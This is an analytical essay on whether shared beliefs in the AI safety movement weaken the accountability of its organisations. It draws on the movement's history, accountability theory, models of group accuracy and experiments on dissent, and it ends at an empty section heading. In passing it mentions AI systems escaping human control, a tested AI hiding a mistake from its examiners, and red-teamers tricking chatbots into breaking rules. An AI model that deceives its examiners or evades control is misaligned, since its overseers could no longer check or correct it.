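# Ideological homogeneity in the AI safety movement and the accountability of its organisations

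## Where the AI safety movement came from and what its critics allege

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders, non-profits and laboratory staff who work mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These harms range from engineered pandemics to AI systems that escape human control, and many members think human extinction is a serious possibility. Much of the movement grew out of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It also drew on the rationalist community, which formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and on the academic study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential.

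Many members of the AI safety movement still share beliefs, funders and friends. Critics say that this ideological homogeneity, or similarity of beliefs and values, makes it hard for the movement's organisations to find and admit their own mistakes. Others reply that people with a common mission hold one another accountable to it, or that money and competition better explain the organisations' failures. Both sides cite the movement's history.

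### Origins

In the mid-1990s a mailing list called the Extropians brought together transhumanists, people who look forward to technology remaking the human condition. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that its members included the teenage Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. They were optimists, and around 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity, a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities, as fast as possible.

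In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that it turned to preventing disaster in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Justen finds the same worry in a technical agenda Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. By either account, the founder of the movement's oldest organisation reversed his position on the movement's central question within a few years.

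Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It was initially set up for three years but lasted until 2024. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI gradually became its main focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the case for AI risk to a wide public. A group blog that the institute started in 2006 also led to LessWrong, the forum where rationalists still argue about AI.

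Effective altruism (EA) began with a concern for global poverty. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. According to an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard (October 2026), Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

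That same year GiveWell began to advise Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on their giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the collaboration became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It became the main grantmaker for AI safety, though its leaders were sceptical at first.

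Each side can cite their conversion in its favour. An early post on the GiveWell blog granted that the values of people at the Singularity Institute "overlap strongly with ours" but advised that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) then presented a sharp critique to the institute's own supporters on LessWrong. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted the reply in the institute's favour. By 2016 he had changed his mind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy because he judged it important, neglected and reasonably tractable. In *Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, an essay for Open Philanthropy,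 he recalled that he had seen the subject as a "strange preoccupation" of EA and said he now thought the community had been early to spot something important.

Defenders of the movement will conclude that argument persuaded a sceptic, while its critics will conclude that the group absorbed a funder. Muehlhauser later ran the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance. The essays alone don't settle which reading is right, but they do show that open, pointed criticism took place and that its target conceded much of it.

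Members of the same circles also helped start the companies whose products they feared. In 2010, the year DeepMind was founded, Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Legg and Demis Hassabis, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Two researchers close to EA, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, attended the founding dinner, and each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. In 2021 Amodei and six other senior staff, who reportedly distrusted the leadership's commitment to safety, founded Anthropic.

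### Common premises and old quarrels

The three traditions share a habit of expected-value reasoning, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the action with the highest total. The method is useful in global health, where Ord showed that some programmes do so much more good per dollar than others that a donor who fails to prioritise can easily lose 99% of the achievable benefit.

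By the same arithmetic, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, also counts everyone who might live later, which makes the expected benefit far larger than that of almost any other project. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, the expected number of living people saved falls to eight, and mosquito nets may well be a better use of the money. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the conclusion depends on whose judgement the donor trusts.

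Critics describe the outlook less favourably. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions over present concerns, which is a stronger claim than many adherents make. It also describes EA's practitioners as having a narrow view of human reason, taken from decision theory and economics. Members would acknowledge using calculations of this kind but dispute that their view is narrow.

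EA members share a method but still reach different conclusions. Open Philanthropy once granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff report that some members think the grant sped up a dangerous race. Its defenders answer that without the grant OpenAI would have raised funds slightly earlier or from someone else, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. Both sides ask what would have happened otherwise, as EA teaches, but neither can check. An environmental funder can count birds or measure carbon dioxide, but a funder trying to prevent human extinction has few such indicators and must rely on its own view of where AI is heading.

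Members of the movement disagree about how AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe. People around MIRI held that aligning AI with human values is extremely hard and that progress may leap ahead suddenly. Christiano, Amodei and Karnofsky expected gradual progress and a more manageable problem, so working inside the industry made sense to them. The dispute continues over Anthropic, which some people close to Yudkowsky regard as hypocritical and many around Open Philanthropy regard as a cautious developer that might set a standard for the rest. Eric Drexler, at Bostrom's institute, argued in 2019 that safety researchers focused too much on AI systems with goals of their own, when collections of narrower services were more likely.

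### Four kinds of sameness

Campos and Schiff report the complaint, which they attribute to Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". The word covers several things that critics tend not to distinguish.

Demographic sameness, meaning similarity of sex, race, class or schooling, is the easiest kind of homogeneity to count but the least direct evidence about belief. It may also have causes outside the movement. Sandberg writes that a team of varied backgrounds and disciplines proved valuable at the Future of Humanity Institute, but that Oxford's hiring rules made senior appointments from outside philosophy nearly impossible and sometimes kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

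Political homogeneity would mean that members share views on the state, markets and regulation. Outsiders disagree about the movement's politics. Justen describes the typical safety advocate as broadly pro-technology, unlike AI's left-leaning critics, yet officials in the Trump administration treat the movement's members as opponents. Members are also divided between those who campaign for a halt to AI development and those who work at AI companies.

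Moral sameness is agreement about what matters, such as that suffering counts equally wherever it occurs, that actions should be judged by their consequences, and that future people have claims on us. Expectations about AI are separate, since someone may share all these values and still doubt that machines will soon surpass people or that they will be hard to control. Justen's account suggests that the movement's firmest basic agreement is about these expectations. Even its feuding camps think powerful AI will probably arrive within a decade or so and may well end badly, though they disagree about how suddenly it will arrive and what to do about it.

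GiveWell and the Singularity Institute had similar values but different expectations, and GiveWell criticised the institute frankly in their early dealings. This shows why it is useful to distinguish shared values from shared expectations. A remedy has to address the kind of sameness that causes the problem, since a laboratory could hire equal numbers of men and women, or of Democrats and Republicans, and still employ nobody who doubts its forecast.

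Labels are poor evidence for any of the four. Amodei says that he is not part of EA, and *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by an insider, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety. People who drop the label may still hold the same beliefs. Well-informed people often agree because the evidence is good, so agreement is not a fault in itself. The worry is about agreement that would continue even if the evidence turned against the shared view.

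### What accountability consists of

People often use "accountability" as general praise for decent conduct. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

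Suppose a foundation pays a small non-profit to test whether a chatbot helps people make poisons. The non-profit is the actor and the foundation is the forum. The grant agreement obliges the team to report after a year. The grant officer asks why the team wrote its test questions only in English, and judges the work too limited. The foundation can then refuse to renew the grant. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough for accountability, and they may be as informal as a damaged reputation.

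Bovens values transparency and public participation but counts neither as accountability. If the team merely posts its results online, it is being transparent, but nobody in particular has the task of examining them. If it asks the public which poisons to test for, people take part before the work is done but don't judge it afterwards. The 2012 exchange between Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute came closer to accountability because it involved questions, a judgement and a possible loss of donations, though the institute's director had no formal duty to reply.

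If the grant officer had trained with the test team, read the same forum and shared its view of which poisons matter, the formal relationship would be unchanged. The officer could still ask about a poison the team had overlooked, but neither the officer nor the team would think of it. Critics of the movement have this kind of failure in mind, and an organisation chart would not show it.

### The charge and its links

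Three groups make this criticism, and they mean different things by it. Scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, object that the movement's concerns are too narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that researchers who define the field by future catastrophe sideline work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and that how a field is defined affects who counts as an expert.

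Some members of EA make a similar complaint. *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, a set of reform proposals, says that "value-aligned" ought to describe anyone dedicated to doing the most good, but that in practice members use it for people who hold a particular set of philosophical, political and methodological views.

Republican politicians and commentators in the United States criticise the movement from the right. Many in the Trump administration think EA spreads exaggerated fears about AI, and their allies among technology investors suspect established companies such as Anthropic of using safety arguments to get rules that shut out smaller rivals.

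Critics with such different aims can all be right that the movement is insular without agreeing on what it is missing. Still, most versions of the charge rest on the same argument:

1. Members of the movement share beliefs.
2. Shared beliefs reduce the challenge that members offer one another.
3. Less challenge weakens the accountability of the movement's organisations.
4. Outsiders, or a deliberate pluralism of values, disciplines and interests, would repair the damage.

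Counting can partly settle whether members share beliefs, once it is clear which of the four kinds of sameness is meant. It is harder to establish that shared beliefs weaken criticism. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. But it also quotes an independent researcher, Alex Altair, on how much easier it is to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Karnofsky made a stronger point in 2016, when he wrote that people who share his foundation's basic premises are uniquely useful to it as critics as well as collaborators. A critic who accepts the goal can concentrate on weak steps in the plan, but may give little attention to the goal itself or the forecast behind it. If both observations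 are sound, shared beliefs should improve criticism of methods but weaken criticism of premises.

Weak accountability can have causes other than ideological homogeneity. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinised research papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. A company whose staff held a wide range of views could do the same for commercial reasons. Organisations can also criticise themselves without being accountable. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit close to the rationalists, shut down one of its core programmes because its staff feared that they had helped to speed up AI. The decision was candid and a real sacrifice, but it depended on the staff's own conscience.

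Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that researchers on social harms join political discussions of AI safety alongside researchers on catastrophe. This would bring in people who question the movement's premises, but under Bovens's distinction between participation and accountability, their presence would not by itself make the movement accountable to them. Someone would also have to be obliged to answer their questions and stand to lose something by answering badly.

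## Theory: when shared beliefs weaken self-criticism and when they help it

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer gave a detailed account of how shared beliefs could weaken criticism, drawing on five years' experience of effective altruism (EA). Her essay, published on EA's online forum, argued against the movement's habit of preferring "value-aligned" people for jobs and grants.

### How alignment wears down correction

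Cremer grants that the habit makes sense at first, since a team that already agrees on aims, methods and working habits reaches its next target faster than one that has to debate the merits of the scientific method every week.

Shared beliefs later weaken self-criticism, because the group stops noticing some of its assumptions. Cremer distinguishes assumptions that a group has examined and agreed on from those it has absorbed without examination. EA's members openly hold that resources should go where they do the most good. She thinks many of them also believe, with far less examination, that technological progress is valuable and that intelligence is supremely useful. Some know that other people reject these beliefs. Others don't realise that they are assuming anything, and colleagues who share the assumptions are unlikely to point this out.

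Selection then strengthens the pattern. Leaders fund and hire people who think as they do, and staff move between funders and the organisations they fund. People who feel out of place leave or never apply. Each round of hiring narrows the group's idea of who counts as aligned, and leaders use that narrower idea in the next round.

By this stage the group has begun to lose its ability to correct itself. Cremer writes that EA's members prize criticism and respect a clever objection on a point of detail. She sees this as part of the problem, because frequent small disagreements reassure everyone that the group is checking itself. Someone who questions a premise risks looking as if they have failed to understand it, especially where members revere their leaders for their intelligence. Outside critics need an influential insider who finds their complaint plausible enough to ask for the time and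 money to investigate it properly. The more alike the insiders are, the less likely critics are to find one.

Cremer concludes that EA may have confused efficiency with effectiveness, moving quickly towards goals it has not examined enough. She acknowledges that her evidence, which comes from her own experience and from conversations, is weak, and says she doesn't know how far the mechanism operates in practice. She asks members to define value alignment, find out how much of it is useful, and treat EA's ultimate goal as an open question.

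Some readers defended the movement's narrowness. One argued that almost every moral theory counts preventing extinction as good, so people who work on it resemble an interest group more than a government and needn't represent all of humanity. Another observed that people who fear an imminent catastrophe may accept being wrong about many other things, much as a young company may worry more about being slow than being wrong. These replies answer a complaint about values better than one about forecasts, because a group may agree with everyone else that extinction is bad and still be mistaken about what would cause it. If Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did speed up a dangerous race, as some members think, faster work of the same kind would have made things worse.

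### What funders do without meaning to

Grants can filter opinion even without hiring. The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes a blog critical of EA, argued in 2023 that the movement's money gives ideas prestige they would otherwise lack, for example through institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, draws scholars to topics such as existential risk by funding research posts, and affects which opinions get published.

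Some scholars may write what they expect a donor to like, but Thorstad points out that funding can shift research towards the donor's views even when everyone is sincere, because funders look for and reward work they find convincing. Suppose a hundred honest researchers apply to a foundation. Half think advanced AI is very dangerous, as the foundation's staff do, and half doubt it. The staff are persuaded by 30 of the 50 worried proposals and 10 of the 50 sceptical ones. Three-quarters of the funded work now comes from the worried half, although nobody has changed their mind. If the staff later consult the literature to check their views, they will find that most experts agree with them.

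A defender could explain the same figures by suggesting that the worried researchers wrote better proposals, in which case the foundation did its job. The list of winners doesn't show whether that is true. To find out, someone would have to give the same hundred proposals to reviewers who don't share the foundation's outlook and compare the grades. Thorstad himself admires EA's willingness to pay for scholarship and concedes that some distortion may come with it.

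### The arithmetic of agreement

Cremer and Thorstad both describe processes that reduce the variety of opinion in a group. For numerical estimates, the diversity prediction theorem gives an exact formula for the value of that variety.

Let θ be the true value, x₁ to xₙ the members' guesses, and c the average of the guesses. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the group's average, c, equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses (their average squared distance from c). To see why, note that each guess's error is its difference from c plus the error of c. When we square that sum and average it over the members, the cross-terms vanish because the differences from c add up to zero.

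Suppose two groups of three people guess how many years it will take AI to acquire some ability, and the true answer is 20.

| Guesses | Group average | Members' average squared error | Variance of guesses | Squared error of group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 32 | 30 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10, 30, 32 | 24 | 114.7 | 98.7 | 16 |

The groups differ in one person. A guess of 10 is further from the truth than a guess of 28, so the lower group has worse guessers on average. It still does far better as a group, because the guess of 10 is wrong in the opposite direction from the other two and cancels part of their error.

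If the person who guessed 10 listens to two admired colleagues and moves to 28, that person is closer to the truth, but the group's squared error rises from 16 to 100 even though nobody else has changed their guess. Cremer worried about members who defer to leaders they consider cleverer than themselves, and the example shows how such deference can be sensible for the individual yet make the group less accurate.

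The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't show that disagreement is useful in itself. If the true value is 20 and three colleagues guess 19, 20 and 21, their average is exactly right. Replacing the 19 with a 10 moves the average to 17, which gives a squared error of 9. Dissent helps when everyone else leans the same way. An organisation also seldom averages its members' views, since it must either release a system or hold it back. And for a quantity such as the probability of extinction, nobody can look up the true value to learn which way the group leans.

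A similar calculation applies to reviewers who look for mistakes. Suppose five people check a safety plan and each overlooks 30% of serious flaws. If their oversights are independent, all five miss a given flaw with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose they share an assumption that hides 10% of the flaws from all of them. If each also misses about 22% of the remaining flaws, each still misses 30% overall, so no individual's record looks any worse. But the chance that all five miss a given flaw is now the hidden 10% plus about 0.05% from chance, roughly forty times what it was before.

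Adding more reviewers who share the assumption can't reduce the share of flaws the whole panel misses below 10%. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws, independently of each other, would both miss only 9%. Replacing one of the original five with an outsider who misses half of all flaws but doesn't share the assumption would cut the share the panel misses to about 5%.

These results depend on the figure of one in ten, which is invented. If the shared assumption hid only one flaw in a thousand, the five insiders would all miss a flaw 0.34% of the time, and swapping one of them for the less skilled outsider would raise that rate to 0.45%. So the case for outsiders depends on the size of the blind spot, which nobody has measured for the AI safety movement. Members could hardly measure it alone, because their records would leave out any flaw that none of them can see.

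### Settling too early

A group may also begin with varied opinions and lose them too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer simulations of researchers who choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that they can judge only by trying it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) illustrates the set-up with doctors deciding whether to prescribe a new drug. In each round the doctors prescribe whichever drug they think is better, observe their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to, and revise their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence.

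A small example shows how sharing results can lead a group to abandon the better option. An old drug cures half of all patients. A new one cures either 60% or 40%, and the true figure is 60%. Two doctors each put the chance that the new drug is better at 60%, so each gives it to ten patients, while all their colleagues lean towards the old drug. One doctor sees four recoveries and the other sees five. By Bayes's rule, four recoveries lower a belief of 60% to 40%, and five leave it unchanged. If the two share their results, both fall to 40% and go back to the old drug. Nobody is then trying the new one, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If they don't share their results, the doctor who saw five recoveries carries on, and her later results will probably show that the new drug is better and persuade her colleagues. The first doctor's bad luck isn't extreme, since a drug that cures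 60% of patients will cure four or fewer in a group of ten about one time in six.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone hears from everyone with rings in which each person hears only from two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner and were more often wrong. His real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, found no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients because he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the field returned to it only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported the species in 1984, work that won them the 2005 Nobel Prize. Palmer had worked carefully, and his readers had reasonable grounds to believe him. However, philosophers who later ran a digital analysis of the published research dispute that the episode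 shows harm from too much communication, and suspect that clear examples of such harm are hard to find.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that less communication helped only when researchers were few, data were scarce and the rival theories were hard to tell apart. Zollman had given the two methods success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. In groups of ten with 1,000 trials each per round, raising the better rate to 0.51 cut the ring's advantage over the fully connected network to less than two percentage points, and from 0.525 upwards the advantage disappeared. In groups of 100 at Zollman's original rates, the ring found the better method 100% of the time and the fully connected network 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, against 20 for the fully connected network.

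Only some AI safety work fits that description. A team that tests whether users can trick a chatbot into breaking its rules can collect thousands of results in a day. There is little direct data on whether an AI system far more capable than today's would turn against its makers, and people who disagree about this may expect current systems to behave in much the same way. Zollman's worry is therefore more plausible for the movement's long-range forecasts than for its everyday engineering.

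Even there, limiting communication between colleagues is a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer researchers who keep testing an unpromising theory, or rules that require more data before anyone accepts or rejects one. Zollman found that strongly held initial beliefs also keep rival theories alive, and that the fully connected group does best when its members hold such beliefs. Stubborn members who also hear little from one another may never agree. He concluded that a community needs variety for a time, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that mechanisms that preserve variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. In simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, better-connected groups also did better when some participants were trying to sway everyone else, which matters for researchers who work alongside companies with large sums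 at stake.

In Zollman's simulations, researchers begin with random beliefs, so every group starts out varied. Cremer, by contrast, describes a group whose leaders choose members partly for what they already believe. If every doctor in the example had started at 40%, none would have tried the new drug, no matter who talked to whom. On this reasoning, decisions about whom to hire and fund matter more than whether people share an office.

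### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

Criticism can be frequent and still have no effect. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), asks what a community must do for criticism to turn its members' opinions into knowledge. She starts from the point that data support a theory only together with background assumptions, so the same data can support different theories when the assumptions differ. If an AI system under test hides a mistake from its examiners, a researcher who expects advanced AI to deceive people will see an early warning, while one who thinks such systems imitate patterns in their training text will see imitation. A panel with only one kind of researcher may never realise that it has made an assumption.

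Longino's safeguard is criticism from people with other points of view, and she sets four conditions for it to work:

- The community has publicly recognised places for criticism of evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to that criticism, so that it does more than tolerate dissent.
- It has public standards to which critics can appeal.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters.

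The last condition does not give everyone an equal say on every subject. Longino adds in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised 2025) that people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it.

The movement easily meets the requirement that there be places for criticism, since Cremer published her complaint on EA's own forum and readers argued with her there. The Singularity Institute's 2012 reply to Karnofsky suggests that the movement has also changed some beliefs in response to criticism. Equal authority is much harder to achieve in a field with one main grantmaker. If Thorstad is right, the agreement in the field's literature partly reflects economic power, even though nobody has used that power to silence anyone.

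Longino's account of public standards says that a community need attend only to criticism that bears on its goals, which spares researchers from answering every eccentric. But she also says that critics may challenge the standards themselves. Philosophers have noted that a community that ignores an attack on its goals therefore seems both to satisfy her account and to violate it. Cremer complains of this situation. Someone who tells a safety researcher that their test is badly designed has a claim to an answer under the first rule, but someone who says that preventing extinction should not dominate their spending may not.

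### The case for a shared mission

Nearly all geologists accept plate tectonics because the evidence for it is good, and nobody proposes to improve geology by recruiting people who reject the theory. If the arguments for AI risk are strong, people who study them carefully should come to agree, and an outsider who finds their agreement suspicious may know less about the subject than they do.

When people join a movement because they already agree with it, their agreement is weaker evidence that its views are right, though it isn't evidence against those views. The opinions of people who examined the arguments before they had any reason to belong would be stronger evidence. Karnofsky's change of mind between 2012 and 2016 is an example, although he already shared many of the Singularity Institute's values.

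Shared beliefs also make organisations easier to run. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents an economic model of firms whose members share beliefs and values. In the model, managers of these firms delegate more and monitor less, coordination is quicker, and staff are more satisfied, work harder, communicate more and spend less effort lobbying for their own interests. The firms also experiment less and gather less information.

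Less monitoring is only partly a loss of accountability. Managers check on their staff to catch people who are pursuing some other aim and to catch honest mistakes. Shared values make the first check less necessary but do little to replace the second. A director whose test team cares about preventing disaster has less reason to worry that the team will hide an alarming result to please a customer, but still needs to ask whether the test was any good.

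The strongest argument for a shared mission is that it helps employees hold leaders to account. Employees who joined because of a promise about safety will notice and care if leaders drop it, while those who joined for the salary have no particular reason to object. Some will give up pay or a job over it, as the founders of Anthropic reportedly did when they left OpenAI. Longino's account supports this argument. She holds that when a community professes public standards, it adopts criteria that anyone may use to evaluate it, including people who don't share all its standards. A company whose only stated aim is to make money has given its staff and outsiders no such grounds for complaint about safety.

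Social pressure can enforce those standards, but not always to good effect. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse how shared beliefs and values give rise to norms, and why people may enforce norms that go against their own views. Staff in a laboratory might all privately doubt that building powerful AI is the best way to make it safe, and still frown on a colleague who says so. The pressure that keeps a leader to a promise can also keep staff to a strategy they no longer believe in. Li and Van den Steen find such norms more likely in attractive organisations, perhaps because people there have more to lose.

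Disagreement about values also makes it harder for researchers to rely on each other's results. Longino's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Torsten Wilholt's argument that every study requires choices about how to balance false alarms against missed effects, and that these choices reflect a view of which mistake would be worse. Someone who relies on a colleague's result therefore trusts the colleague's values as well as their honesty and skill. A laboratory that fears releasing a dangerous model will accept many false alarms. If it adopts a test designed by people who mainly fear delaying a harmless product, it may take "no danger found" as stronger reassurance than the designers intended.

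Mixed teams can also make it unclear who is responsible. Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla consider collaborations in which specialists work to different methodological standards that their colleagues can't inspect. They ask who could answer for the result, even though the differences might cancel out and leave it reliable. In Bovens's terms, a forum could question the conclusion, but nobody would be able to explain all of it.

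### When each argument holds

The two sides are partly describing different failures. Shared beliefs help when the main danger is that an organisation's leaders will abandon its mission for money or power, since committed staff can recognise a betrayal. They do harm when leaders are sincere but mistaken, because staff who share their beliefs are likely to make the same mistake. A laboratory that sells AI products faces both dangers, so committed staff may protect it well against the first and hardly at all against the second.

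When results come quickly and clearly, a false assumption soon causes visible problems, even if everyone in the group holds it. If results come late or never, the group depends on someone who already doubts the assumption. Members may also argue that they agree because the evidence supports their view, and this defence is stronger when they reached the view independently than when funders and employers chose them for holding it.

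It also matters what members share. Lu Hong and Scott Page showed mathematically that, on sufficiently difficult problems, a varied group of problem-solvers can be expected to beat a group of the best individual ones. Singer and Garzino Demo, who apply the result to teams of AI agents in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), explain that one member's method can make progress where another's has stalled. In Hong and Page's model, though, all members judge solutions by the same measure. The result therefore supports a team that differs in its methods and expectations, but not one that disagrees about its goal. For an AI developer, that would mean hiring people who want to prevent disasters but doubt the company's forecast of how one might happen.

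Cremer would reply that the goal itself needs examining, and that colleagues who have all accepted it are badly placed to do that. Her opponents can answer that there isn't time, and they have a point if dangerous AI is only a few years away. But the belief that time is short is one of the forecasts the movement's members share. An organisation that cites it to put off hearing from dissenters is relying on a claim those dissenters might dispute.

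## Experiments on dissent, persuasion and auditing

Psychologists test whether dissent improves decisions by giving small groups a problem with a known answer. In one common design, the "hidden profile", the facts that every member knows favour a poor option, while most of the facts that favour the best one are divided among the members. The group can find the best option only by pooling its knowledge, and most groups fail. In the first such experiment, published by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided.

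Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help groups choose the right option. They gave some four-member groups information that steered everyone towards the same wrong option, and gave others information that split them between two wrong options. The split groups did no better, with 12% choosing the right option against 24% of the groups steered towards one. For years afterwards, researchers paid little attention to the idea that disagreement might help.

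### Disagreement among people with different facts

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points about each candidate, and on those sheets C had three good and three bad, while each rival had four good and two bad. The students studied their sheets alone, named a favourite and handed the sheets back. The researchers then used these first choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

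| First choices in the group | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one of the groups that agreed, the members named their favourites, found that they matched and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts. The result did not depend on whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

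The evidence that disagreement helps groups whose members are all wrong rests on few cases, though the benefit of having a member who is right is well supported. If one more like-minded group had found the answer, the difference between those groups and the ones that disagreed would not have been statistically significant (the p-value would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.11). The researchers also grouped students by opinions they had formed themselves, so disagreement was not assigned entirely at random.

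Early agreement cut discussion short in the like-minded groups, much as Cremer's account of EA would predict. But the members of each group always had the missing facts between them. If nobody at an AI company knows the fact that would change its plans, longer discussion won't uncover it. The students also shared a goal, like the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model, so the result doesn't show how colleagues with different goals would behave.

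### Appointed critics and sincere ones

An organisation whose staff agree can ask one of them to argue the other side, a technique known as devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that reviews find it improves group decisions, but add that the improvement may come from the structured debate that accompanies it.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read other people's views, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and a third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. When the third person dissented, some participants believed the argument was sincere, and others believed the experimenter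 had asked for it. The words were identical, but participants who believed the critic was appointed mainly thought of further reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. In case uncertainty about the advocate's real opinion had been the problem, they told some participants that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate disagreed with it, and told the rest nothing. A sincere dissenter helped more than the advocate did in any of these three conditions.

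More ideas don't always lead to a better decision, and reading a stranger's opinion differs from arguing with a colleague. Still, the finding suggests that when an AI developer appoints someone to argue against a release, the exercise could leave staff more confident in a view they already held. This matters less for engineers whose job is to break a system's safeguards. If one of them gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the flaw is real whatever the engineer believes. Sincerity matters most in arguments about premises, where the critic can't demonstrate a flaw in this way.

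### The mixed record of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s, arguing that cohesive groups tend to agree without testing their decisions. His evidence came largely from case studies of foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Anyone who starts from a disaster and looks for silenced doubts will probably find some, because most decisions involve doubts that someone kept quiet.

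Experiments have supported parts of Janis's theory. Matie Flowers (1977) gave 40 four-person teams a problem to solve and varied how well the members knew one another and how their leader behaved. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but cohesion, which is central to the theory, had no clear effect. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled the existing tests and found that cohesion based on members liking one another tended to worsen decisions, while cohesion based on commitment to the task tended to improve them.

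The AI safety movement has both kinds of cohesion, so members who defend a shared mission can point to the benefit of commitment in Mullen's result, and critics can point to the friendships. Other studies of groupthink asked people afterwards how much dissent there had been. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that people who believe dissent produces good decisions may remember more of it when things went well.

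### Four months of argument about extinction

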